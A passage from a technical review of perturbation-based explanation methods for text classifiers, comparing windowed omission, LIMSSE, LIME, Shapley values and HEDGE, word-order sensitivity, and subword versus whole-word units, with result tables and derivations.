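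The convolutional network is an exception. On Yelp, omitting one word at a time scored 0.61, below the random baseline of 0.66, and omitting seven scored only 0.70. Poerner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that removal methods lose sensitivity when a text has more relevant words than the window covers. This network keeps only the strongest response to each pattern, so if "great" is removed from one sentence, a "great" elsewhere can produce a similar response and the output barely changes. LIMSSE, which presents each run alone so that copies elsewhere in the text can't have this effect, scored 0.91 on the same network.

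Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the test has weaknesses. A positive review may contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. The hit rule also accepts any word in the right sentence, so it doesn't distinguish an explanation that singles out the relevant words from one that spreads relevance over nearby words.

They therefore also checked the methods against newsgroup posts in which people had listed the relevant words. LIMSSE with raw scores picked a listed word in 76% to 85% of cases, and seven-word omission did so in 44% to 77%. However, these lists can leave out words that a network uses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the corpus, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network has probably learned to associate it with that topic, but no annotator would mark it.

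Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, adapted the stitched-document test to detectors that label a text as human or machine-written. Two of their three detectors are transformers trained for the task. SHAP did best in the automated tests, ahead of LIME and of Anchor, which explains a prediction with a rule about which words are present. They did not include a method that samples runs of words, so the comparison does not show whether LIMSSE's advantage on Yelp would carry over to transformers.

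### Finding the subject of a verb

The other test involves words that can be farther apart. A network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the subject "children" makes the verb plural. Poerner and colleagues trained four recurrent networks that were right about 99% of the time. They examined about 1.4 million correct predictions and counted a hit when an explanation ranked the subject first.

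The table gives the share of hits in both tests for the two best-known networks.

| Explanation | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Verb number, GRU | Verb number, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, 1 word | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Omission, 3 words | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Omission, 7 words | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion, 1 word | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, 3 words | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
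| Occlusion, 7 words | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| LIMSSE, raw scores | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Random word | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Word just before the verb | – | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |

LIMSSE falls to between 0.62 and 0.67 across the four networks, no better than always naming the last word before the verb. Layer-wise relevance propagation stays at about 0.9. It passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. This requires access to the network's internals but does not involve removing any text.

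Poerner and colleagues expected the failure, since LIMSSE cannot discover a dependency longer than its substrings. In one of their sentences, a long phrase about the return of Christianity to some islands in the Norse era separates the subject "information" from its verb "is". No six-word substring contains both the subject and the end of that phrase. The network also treats every substring as if the verb came directly after it. A singular verb is a reasonable prediction after "about the return", even though "return" is not the subject. As a result, LIMSSE marks any singular noun in the sentence.

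On the roughly 20,000 sentences where a network predicted the wrong number, a method scored a hit if it ranked a noun with the predicted number first. LIMSSE reached 0.52 to 0.55 and layer-wise relevance propagation 0.52 to 0.63. The gap is probably smaller here because many of these errors come from a misleading noun close to the verb, and a short substring can contain that noun.

An explanation that ranks another word above the subject may still be right, because the model may have used that word. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to LSTM language models and found that they predict verb number well where the subject gets higher scores than the other words, and worse where it does not. A network that is right 99% of the time probably uses the subject in most sentences, but the test assumes this for every sentence.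 In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue to a plural verb, but an explanation that ranks it first gets no credit.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, rebuilt the test with natural sentences for BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. They compared only methods that use the network's internals, and noted that removal methods require an extra pass through the model for every altered text. Their benchmark would suit testing windowed removal on transformers, the comparison missing here.

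### Why one window size cannot serve both tests

The averaging formula explains much of the table. Two neighbouring words share all but one of their windows, so when one score is subtracted from the other, the shared windows cancel:

φ(t+1) − φ(t) = (1/N) × [ drop for the window from t+1 to t+N − drop for the window from t−N+1 to t ]

Suppose only the subject matters, and any window that covers it lowers the class score by 1. With N = 1, the subject scores 1 and its neighbours 0. With N = 7, the subject still scores 1, but the words next to it score 6/7. That lead of 1/7 is easily lost if a nearby window also removes another noun, or breaks the syntax badly enough to disturb the network's output. The top score then moves to a different word, which counts as a miss in the verb test because only one particular word is the right answer.

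In the Yelp test the same blurring does almost no harm, since a word next to the right one is usually in the same sentence and counts as a hit. A wide window can even help there, because it can remove redundant words together, such as both adjectives in "great food and friendly staff". But it can't help when the redundant words are further apart, which may be why the convolutional network gained so little from a seven-word window.

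The best window width depends on the removal operator as well as on the task. With single words, occlusion beats omission on every network in the verb test (0.85 to 0.91 against 0.79 to 0.81). Poerner and colleagues suggest that an empty placeholder disturbs the sentence structure less than a deletion. But wider windows hurt occlusion more. On the GRU, going from one word to seven lowers occlusion from 0.91 to 0.64 and omission only from 0.81 to 0.76.

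There is no need to choose one width for a single document, since running N = 1, 3 and 7 on a 100-word text takes about 300 calls, a tenth of the number LIMSSE uses. If removing a single word causes a large drop, wider windows mostly make it harder to see which word mattered. But when removing single words has no effect and removing seven-word windows has a large one, the text contains redundant evidence close together, and showing the reader the whole window is more accurate. A fixed width will still cut across phrases, as in "not good. It", which is the reason to look for phrase boundaries instead.

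### How far transformer classifiers use word order

Researchers usually test how much a transformer relies on word order by shuffling the words and checking whether the prediction changes.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested classifiers built on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, by shuffling the words in sentences the classifiers had labelled correctly. On SST-2, a set of one-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative, 84% of the predictions stayed correct. At least 75% stayed correct on four other tasks, most of which involve comparing two texts. Accuracy fell to chance only on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

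Pham and colleagues also ran LIME on RoBERTa before and after shuffling. The average size of a word's score changed by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, a task about whether one text follows from another, but by only about 0.008 on the other tasks. These small changes support scores that ignore position less strongly than they seem to, because the examples were all ones that RoBERTa had classified correctly in all five shuffled versions. This excluded the sentences in which order mattered most. An unchanged average size also doesn't show that each word kept its own score.

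Word order may matter little, at least for sentiment, because one word is often enough to predict the label. When a dictionary listed LIME's top-ranked word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94% of the time. Pham and colleagues estimate that a single word is enough for at least 60% of the SST-2 sentences.

In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) offer the more general explanation that word order often repeats information the words already give. They trained a language model to restore scrambled sentences. It restored 95% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one of the two nouns can do the throwing, but only 51% of sentences like "Sam beats John". RoBERTa's predictions were more likely to survive scrambling when the original order was easy to recover,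 though the interval for the overall effect (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero. Ease of recovery hardly mattered on SST-2, but it mattered a lot on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and on COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible of two alternatives. Sentences like "Sam beats John" seem to be the minority. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports that people and a language model could work out who did what to whom without word order in about 85% to 90% of sampled sentences.

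The newest test, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), also covers current language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled single words, two-word runs and three-word runs in two collections for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI is the older collection, and ANLI contains examples that annotators wrote to fool strong models. They report the percentage of above-chance performance that remains after shuffling, so 100 means no loss and 0 means guessing. On this scale, Pham and colleagues' 84% for SST-2 becomes 68.

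| Task and model | Single words shuffled | Two-word runs shuffled | Three-word runs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment), BERT-type average | 68 | 77 | 81 |
| RTE (inference), BERT-type average | 51 | 64 | 70 |
| CoLA (grammar), BERT-type average | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| MNLI (inference), Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | 61 | 69 |
| MNLI (inference), OLMo 3 32B | 52 | 65 | 72 |
| ANLI (harder inference), Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 27 | 34 |
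| ANLI (harder inference), OLMo 3 32B | 2 | 15 | 20 |

The upper and lower rows are not strictly comparable, because Pham and colleagues shuffled one sentence of each pair and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled both. But within each row, keeping runs of two or three words together recovers part of the performance lost to shuffling. This indirectly supports LIMSSE's idea, since much of the word order that these models use is local. The ANLI results also suggest the idea has limits, because most of the loss remains even when three-word runs are kept intact.

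The difference between MNLI and ANLI comes largely from the data. Many contradictions in MNLI contain "not", "no" or "never" in the second sentence, and a model can often guess the label from such words regardless of their position. Shuffling reduced OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 10 points less on items that a simple classifier could solve from the second sentence alone than on the rest.

Smaller transformers trained for a single task vary just as widely. In the same experiments, shuffling cut RoBERTa's score on CoLA from 58.8 to 1.7, but only from 89.9 to 85.2 on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are. A newer architecture can be more sensitive than an older one. On a paraphrase task, ModernBERT's score fell from 84.1 to 63.9, while BERT's fell from 81.9 to 73.5.

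Sentiment predictions can depend on word order more than SST-2 suggests. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (2025) reports that after adjacent words in laptop reviews were swapped, mean agreement with the original predictions was 0.79 for Gemma-27b and 0.58 for Gemma-2b. These models reasoned step by step from a few worked examples, so the results may not apply to a classifier trained on thousands of labelled reviews.

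Word order still affects the network's internal numbers. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares BERT's averaged representation of a text before and after shuffling. The similarity is 0.89 when blocks of eight words stay together and 0.72 when every word moves. A classifier trained on top of BERT may or may not use this difference.

The removal operator can also make an explanation depend on word order, even if the classifier ignores order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) cites earlier findings that scrambling makes transformers worse at predicting masked words. An operator that fills gaps with likely words will therefore produce worse replacements in a scrambled text.

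### When ignoring order misleads

LIME's default does less harm the closer a classifier comes to ignoring word order, as a bag-of-words model does. Topic classifiers and many sentiment classifiers probably come fairly close. This holds even when the classifier is wrong to ignore order. If a model predicts "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not", a score for "not" that ignores its position describes the model faithfully, and a more elaborate explanation might make the model's reasoning look better than it is.

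However, averages over a test set are a poor guide to a single prediction. Shuffling changed the label of about one in six correctly classified SST-2 sentences. These are presumably the sentences with negation or contrast, like "not good" in the sample review, and they are also the ones a reader is likely to want explained. Position-free scores are even riskier for judging grammar, for inference without giveaway words, and for any text where swapping two names changes the answer.

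A user can test whether word order matters for a given document with a few dozen calls to the classifier. The first step is to shuffle the document's words ten times and compare the spread of the probabilities with the size of the word scores. If the spread is small, and stays small for some of the altered texts too, word positions add little. If it is large, the user can repeat the test by shuffling runs of two, three and six words. A run length that restores the original probability is a reasonable first choice for the window. If even six-word runs don't restore it, the prediction depends on longer connections, which LIMSSE's substrings are too short to find.

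## Subword tokens or whole words in transformer classifiers

LIMSSE and windowed omission both start from a list of words, but a transformer's tokenizer may split a long or rare word into several tokens. An explanation method can remove these tokens one at a time or remove the whole word. Everyday English words are mostly single tokens, so the choice matters mainly for names, technical terms, misspellings and words with several endings.

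### How a tokenizer cuts a word

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which many current language models use, builds its vocabulary from a large body of text. It starts with single characters or bytes. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs inside words, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches a set size, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

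BERT's WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by joining pairs, but in Hugging Face's reconstruction it scores each pair by dividing the pair's count by the product of its two parts' counts, which favours parts that rarely occur without each other. Suppose "e" occurs 5,000 times, "r" 3,000 times and "er" 500 times, while "q" occurs 60 times, "u" 1,000 times and "qu" 60 times. BPE joins "er" first, because 500 is more than 60, but WordPiece joins "qu" first, because 60/(60 × 1,000) is 0.001 and 500/(5,000 × 3,000) is about 0.00003.

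To split a new text, BPE repeats its joins in the order it learned them. WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. It marks every piece after the first with two hash signs, so "ending" at the end of "spending" is a different entry from the word "ending".

Neither algorithm uses a word's meaning or the classifier's task to decide how to split the word. The number of pieces depends mostly on how common the word was in the tokenizer's training text.

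Removing one piece of a word can leave an unfamiliar sequence or form a different word. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and the program removes "watch". If the program edits the token list directly, the classifier receives the separate tokens "un" and "able", a sequence that probably almost never appeared in its training data. If it rebuilds the text and tokenizes it again, the classifier receives "unable", an ordinary word with another meaning. The score for "watch" then partly measures the effect of adding "unable" to the review.

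Such fragments are common in the altered texts. LIME's random deletions keep a three-piece word whole in about a quarter of the texts, remove it completely in another quarter, and leave part of it in the remaining half. The proportions are the same for Shapley values estimated from random orders. Removing whole words instead of subword tokens leaves no fragments.

### Sum, maximum or mean

Many programs score the tokens and then combine these into word scores, because readers find "heart", "less" and "ness" harder to interpret than "heartlessness".

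Adding token scores to get word scores is a natural choice for Shapley values because it keeps their total unchanged. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) does this to compare two transformer classifiers that label sentences from news articles as biased or unbiased. It uses SHAP to score each token, then adds up the scores within each word.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead gave each word the highest score among its pieces. It compared explanations of BERT classifiers, including those from LIME and SHAP, with the words that people had marked as important. The maximum suits this comparison, since one important piece is enough to highlight the word. But it ignores the other pieces' scores, so a word with pieces at −0.30 and +0.01 gets +0.01. It also gives split words more chances to score high by luck. If all the token scores were independent random noise from the same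 distribution, a three-piece word would outrank a one-piece word three times out of four.

The mean divides the sum by the number of pieces. This removes the advantage of having many pieces, but it understates the importance of words whose effect comes from only one of their pieces.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's raw score for its next word among the input tokens. It follows each token's contribution through the network instead of removing text, but it raises the same problem of combining pieces. In one example, the prompt contains "grape: purple, banana: yellow, apple:" and the next word to be explained is "red". The table applies the three rules to the token scores from this example to show how much the choice of rule can matter.

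| Word | Token scores | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| purple | pur 5.25, ple 0.14 | 5.39 | 5.25 | 2.70 |
| apple | apple 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| grape | gra 1.52, pe 0.08 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| yellow | yellow 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| banana | ban 0.48, ana 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Each rule produces a different ranking. The mean puts "apple" ahead of "purple", while the other two put "purple" first. Only the sum puts "grape" ahead of "yellow". Readers therefore need to know which rule a study used to compute its word scores.

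### When a summed score equals a direct score

Removing the whole word gives it a direct score, so no rule for combining token scores is needed. For Shapley values, one can work out exactly when the sum of the token scores equals that direct score.

Any classifier's output equals a baseline plus a sum of effects, each of which applies only when all the units in a certain set are present. An effect is an interaction if its set contains more than one unit. The Shapley value splits each effect equally among the units in its set.

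Take an effect of size 1 that needs s tokens, k of which belong to the same word. At the token level each of the s tokens gets 1/s, so the word's summed score is k/s. If the word is one unit, its k tokens count as a single member of the set. The set then has s − k + 1 members, and the word's direct score is 1/(s − k + 1). The difference is

k/s − 1/(s − k + 1) = (k − 1)(s − k) / [s(s − k + 1)]

This is zero when k = 1, because only one piece of the word takes part, and when k = s, because the whole interaction lies inside the word. In every other case the summed score is larger. The two scores therefore always agree if no interaction combines two or more pieces of the word with something outside it. Otherwise they agree only if the differences cancel.

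Negation is a typical case where the two methods disagree. If a word in three pieces interacts with "not", then s = 4 and k = 3. Summing the pieces' scores gives the word 3/4 of the effect and "not" 1/4, but removing the word whole gives each 1/2.

That can change the sign of a score. Suppose a classifier gives "unwatchable" a 0.1 probability of being positive and "not unwatchable" a 0.7 probability. It gives 0.5 for an empty text, for "not" alone and for any fragment of the word, with or without "not". The word alone has an effect of −0.4, and the word together with "not" has an additional effect of +0.6. The summed score of "unwatchable" is −0.4 + (3/4 × 0.6) = +0.05. Its direct score is −0.4 + (1/2 × 0.6) = −0.10. Both explanations total +0.2, because "not" gets 0.15 in the first and 0.30 in the second. But a reader of the summed scores would conclude that "unwatchable" slightly favours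 a positive verdict.

Leave-one-out scores behave differently, because their sum can overstate the word's effect. In this example, removing any one piece lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.5, so each piece scores 0.2. The scores sum to 0.6, although removing the whole word also lowers the output by only 0.2. The mean and the maximum both give the correct value here, but they fail when any single piece is enough for the classifier to recognise the word, because every piece then scores zero, as duplicate words do.

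LIME's scores for a word's pieces don't add up exactly to the word's score, even when the pieces interact only with each other. If a classifier recognises a word only when it is complete, the word should score 1. But under Mardaoui and Garreau's large-bandwidth formula, the pieces' scores sum to 0.9 when the word is split into three and 0.71 when it is split into five. Summing preserves the total for Shapley values, but that justification doesn't apply to LIME.

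### Extra credit for rare words

Tokenizers cut rare words into more pieces, so summed Shapley values tend to give rare words a larger share of the interactions they take part in. A word's share depends on how many pieces it has compared with the words it interacts with. If two interacting words have two pieces each, each gets 2/4, the same half that a word-level explanation gives. The shares change when a rare word interacts with a common one, such as "not", "very" or "but", which are nearly always single tokens.

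Ghosh's results may contain some of this. For one of the two classifiers, the words with the highest average scores include "heartlessness", "flippantly" and "antisemitic". These are plausible signs of biased writing, and the classifier may well rely on them, but a tokenizer is also likely to split them. Ghosh regards the grouping step as protection against false scores from fragmentation, but the derivation shows that summing can't fully prevent them. Recalculating the scores with whole words as units would show whether the ranking would change.

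Hong and colleagues directly compare subword tokens with whole words, though with their own method instead of Shapley values. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the tokenizer splits the surname into "Dar", "rie" and "ux", which score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, for a sum of 6.05. When Hong and colleagues treat the surname as one component from the start, it scores only 4.12. The total for the prompt stays almost the same, so the difference of 1.93 goes to other words, including "is", which rises from 0.73 to 1.18.

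The cause is probably similar to that in the Shapley case. Their method divides part of the network's output among the components at every layer, and three components together tend to receive more than a single component does. But the summed score can also be lower than the direct score. For "Danielle", which is split into two pieces, the summed score is 1.30 and the direct score is 1.85.

Hong and colleagues consider both subword and word scores useful, because a high score for one subword can indicate what triggers the model's memory of the whole word. Here "rie" scores higher than the start of the surname, which a word-level explanation would not show.

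The choice of output also affects how far the two scores diverge. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so evidence that simply adds up inside the classifier looks like an interaction once converted to a probability. Suppose a classifier works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and two pieces of one word add 1 each while another word adds 2. On the log-odds scale, the split word's summed and direct scores are both 2. On the probability scale, starting from 0.5, they are 0.248 and 0.241, a gap small enough to ignore. The large disagreements come from genuine interactions such as negation, which changing the scale doesn't generally remove.

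### Small decision models explained at both levels

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared words with subword tokens on "System 1" models. These classifiers are language models trained to return probabilities for a list of options in a single pass, without writing any text. TypeSafe AI introduced the format with its model Jev in September 2026, and several others released models with downloadable weights within weeks. Because one call is fast, an explanation with 512 altered texts takes about one to three seconds on the faster models.

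Delaunay compared the units on 100 texts using Tev1-0.8B, a 0.8-billion-parameter model from Together AI. Some of the texts were sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The rest were short emergency-room notes that a program had assembled from templates. The model answered two questions about each text, one with three possible labels and one with a yes-or-no answer.

Delaunay calculated leave-one-out scores, LIME and two versions of KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a weighted regression. One version explains the probability and the other, S1-SHAP, explains the log-odds. Delaunay ran all of these once with whole words as units and once with the model's own BPE tokens. In the word-level runs, the program removed whole words, so the word scores were computed directly.

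To measure fidelity, Delaunay ranked the units by score, removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted answer:

comprehensiveness = (1/5) × Σ [p(full text) − p(text without the top k%)]

Higher comprehensiveness means that the explanation found units the prediction depends on. Sufficiency is the probability lost when only the top units are kept, so lower is better. The table gives comprehensiveness for KernelSHAP on probabilities and for a random ranking. It also includes a test that replaced the removed words with a mask placeholder.

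| Task and question | KernelSHAP, words deleted | KernelSHAP, tokens deleted | KernelSHAP, words masked | Random, words deleted | Random, tokens deleted | Random, words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three labels | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.297 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.466 | 0.156 | 0.180 | 0.234 |
| Emergency notes, three labels | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.426 | 0.056 | 0.101 | 0.111 |
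| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.341 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.086 |

Delaunay concludes that faithfulness scores for tokens stay within 0.03 of those for words. This is correct for comprehensiveness, where the largest difference across the four explanation methods is 0.020. Some of the sufficiency differences in the appendix are larger. On the emergency notes, words do better than tokens by 0.037 with LIME on the three-label question and by 0.036 with leave-one-out on the yes-or-no question.

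The random ranking has higher comprehensiveness with tokens than with words in all four rows, so deleting tokens at random does more harm than deleting the same percentage of words. This is probably because random token deletion can break up words. Deleting 10% of the tokens at random gives a three-piece word a 27% chance of losing at least one piece. KernelSHAP's advantage over random deletion is therefore slightly smaller with tokens than with words, by between 0.009 and 0.033.

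With tokens, the same limit of 512 altered texts also has to cover more units, and even 512 calls don't make the ranking fully stable. In a check on ten texts, KernelSHAP's ranking for the three-label question with 512 calls had a correlation of 0.84 with its ranking from 1,024 calls. With 128 calls, the correlation was only 0.67.

These results are a good argument for using whole words as the default in English, but they come from 100 texts and one small model. Delaunay did not compare the units on the larger models in the study. e-SNLI consists of everyday sentences, most of whose words are probably single tokens, so the two explanations often had nearly the same units. They may differ more on the few words that the tokenizer splits, even though their averages are similar.

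Nor does the experiment support adding up token scores. It compares words removed whole with tokens removed separately, and never tests summed scores.

Even at the word level, what counts as one unit is not always obvious. One emergency note gives a blood pressure of 68/40, which the word-level explanation splits into "40" and "68", with leave-one-out scores of 0.05 and 0.02. A doctor would read them as one measurement, and neither number means much without the other.

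In another of Delaunay's experiments, random changes to the letters of 20% of the longer content words made Tev1-0.8B change its answer on 17% of the e-SNLI examples and lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points. The 9-billion-parameter model Nimble changed only 5% of its answers. Misspelling a word is different from removing one of its subwords, but both leave the model with unfamiliar fragments. Subword explanations are therefore likely to reflect the damage itself more in small models than in large ones.

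Delaunay's planted-rule test could compare tokens and words on a harder task. In this test, the question includes an instruction to treat a harmless note as an emergency if it contains a code word. Some notes described in the appendix contain both the code word "velvet" and the misleading word "velvety". If the tokenizer cuts "velvety" into "velvet" and "y", the model receives the code word's letters in two places. At the word level, KernelSHAP ranked the true code word first in all 24 cases of this type where the models followed the rule. Running the same test with tokens would show whether the piece inside "velvety" receives any credit.

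### Deletion against a mask placeholder

The choice of removal operator affected comprehensiveness more than the choice of unit. On e-SNLI with three labels, S1-SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.664 with whole words deleted and 0.666 with tokens deleted. It fell to 0.598 when Delaunay replaced the words with "[MASK]". Masking lowered comprehensiveness for all four methods in all four combinations of task and question, by 0.063 on average. Changing the unit moved it by 0.009 on average.

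Delaunay attributes the drop to distribution shift, because the models never saw the placeholder during their original training. The random rankings support this explanation. Their comprehensiveness rises with masks in all four rows of the table, so placeholders disturb the model even when they replace words that hardly matter.

The lower values could occur even if masking produces equally good rankings. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing words, and a placeholder still indicates that a word was there, so masking a crucial word may remove less information than deleting it. One could separate the two explanations by producing one ranking with masking and another with deletion, then testing both with the same operator.

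The result also may not carry over to BERT. BERT learned to predict words hidden behind a mask token, so that token appeared many times in its training, at least before it was fine-tuned as a classifier. The models in this study come from a family that learned to predict the next word and had no mask token, so the placeholder is ordinary text that makes little sense to them, much like LIME's UNKWORDZ.

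### What current libraries offer

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package for explaining transformer models that lets users choose tokens, words or sentences as the unit. The default is words, because subword tokens and the special tokens that a model adds can be hard to interpret. The package includes LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. By default it explains the raw class scores, since converting them to probabilities makes each class's value depend on all the others' scores.

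Their comparison table lists Captum, ferret and SHAP as lacking control over the unit. This seems too strict for Captum. Miglani and colleagues describe its functions for language models, which accept tokens, words, phrases or full sentences as units. The user writes a template with a gap for each unit, and can group words from different sentences into one unit, such as "Dave" and "His" in their prompt about a lawyer in Florida. A setting for tokens, words or sentences could not do this. SHAP also has a tokenizer setting. The table probably marks only libraries with a simple switch as having this control.

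ferret scores the tokens that the classifier's own tokenizer produces, so a user who wants words has to combine the scores afterwards. Before comparing word scores from two libraries, it is worth checking whether each one removed the words whole or added up token scores. The test is cheap: remove one split word from the text, run the classifier once, and compare the drop with the leave-one-out score that the library reports for that word.

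### Languages in which a piece of a word has its own meaning

Whole words look like the obvious choice in English because English words have few endings. Turkish adds suffixes one after another, and each usually has its own meaning. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives the five-word sentence "Evlerimizden ayrıldık ve Ankara'ya döndük", which takes eight words in English ("We left our houses and returned to Ankara"). The paper's example of a good split divides the first word into "ev" (house), "ler" (plural), "imiz" (our) and "den" (from).

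Removing a whole Turkish word can remove what English expresses in several words. The verb "gelmeyecekti" means "was not going to come", and its parts are "gel" (come), "me" (not), "yecek" (future) and "ti" (past). An English explanation would give "not" its own score, but a Turkish explanation by whole words gives the verb and its negation a single score, so the reader can't see which of them the classifier reacted to.

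Subword tokens solve this only if the tokenizer splits words in the right places. Altinok notes that standard tokenizers split words into frequent strings of letters, and often break up stems or blur the boundaries between suffixes. A token from a Turkish word may be a whole suffix, part of one, or parts of two.

Where words are split also depends on the size of the vocabulary. According to Altinok's review of earlier work, Kaya and Tantuğ trained Turkish BERT models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 entries, and the larger vocabularies improved results on tasks such as recognising names but not on sentiment. Two sentiment classifiers can therefore be about equally accurate and still divide the same review into different tokens, which makes their token scores hard to compare.

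Linguistic units, each a stem or a suffix, would avoid both problems. Altinok provides a test collection that lists the stem and suffixes of each word, and a library that accepts custom units could use such a list. The removal operator would still need care, because Turkish suffixes change form to fit what comes before them. Deleting "me" from "gelmeyecekti" leaves "gelyecekti", which is not a Turkish word. The positive form is "gelecekti", so the program would have to correct the spelling before sending the text to the classifier.

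## Phrases chosen by a parser or by the classifier's own behaviour

A phrase's effect can differ from the sum of its words' effects, just as a word's effect can differ from the sum of its subword tokens' effects. In "good plot, not good acting", the invented example from the section on LIME's default, removing "not good" raises the score from 0 to 1, so the phrase's leave-one-out score is −1. The leave-one-out scores of its two words add up to −3, because the sum counts the interaction of −2 between them twice.

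| Scoring method | "not" | second "good" | Sum | "not good" as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Shapley value | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Output when only this unit is kept | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The three methods agree on the phrase's score but not on the score of either word. Scoring phrases directly avoids the disagreement, but the program then needs a list of phrases. The thirteen-word sample review contains 91 runs of adjacent words, and most of them, such as "good. It is", are not worth scoring. A parser, which divides a sentence into nested grammatical units, can supply the list. The alternative is to look for groups of words that the classifier treats as a unit.

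### HEDGE: cutting where words interact least

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, derive the phrases from the classifier. Their method, HEDGE, cuts the text in two, then cuts one of the pieces, and continues until only single words remain. It makes each cut where the words on either side interact least.

To measure the interaction between two neighbouring spans A and B, HEDGE compares four altered texts:

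γ(A, B, S) = f(S with A and B) − f(S with A) − f(S with B) + f(S)

Here f is the probability of the predicted class, and S is the set of other spans that stay in the text. A padding token, the filler that normally brings short texts up to a fixed length, replaces every missing word. HEDGE then averages over different sets S:

φ(A, B) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × γ(A, B, S)

where M is the number of spans under consideration, including A and B. To save calls, Chen and colleagues consider only two neighbouring spans, presumably one on each side, so M is at most 4. The formula then gives a weight of 1/3 to the case with both neighbours absent, 1/3 to the case with both present, and 1/6 to each case with one present. One possible cut takes up to 16 altered texts.

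At each step, HEDGE compares every possible cut in the current spans and makes the one with the lowest interaction φ. Suppose it explains a negative verdict on "good plot, not good acting", where f is the example's score with its sign reversed. The cut between "not" and "good" has a φ of +2 and the other three have 0, so "not good" stays together until the last step.

HEDGE scores a span by giving the classifier that span alone:

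ψ(span) = f(span) − highest probability of any other class for the span

In the first section's two-word example, the probability of "negative" was 0.1 for "good", 0.6 for "not" and 0.9 for "not good". HEDGE would score them −0.8, +0.2 and +0.8. Like LIMSSE, it measures a span's effect without its context. Its formula doesn't subtract a baseline, so if a classifier leans towards "negative" on padding alone, neutral spans get positive scores in an explanation of a negative prediction.

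Scoring takes one call per span, and a text of n words yields 2n − 1 spans. Finding the cuts takes more computation. The sample review has 12 possible first cuts, then 11 possible second cuts, and so on, for a total of 78 cuts to evaluate, though a program can reuse many of the results.

### What the tests of HEDGE measured

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, which they trained on SST-2 and on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. They deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and recorded the average drop in the predicted class's probability; a larger drop indicates a better explanation.

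| Method | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, convolutional | SST-2, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, convolutional | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |

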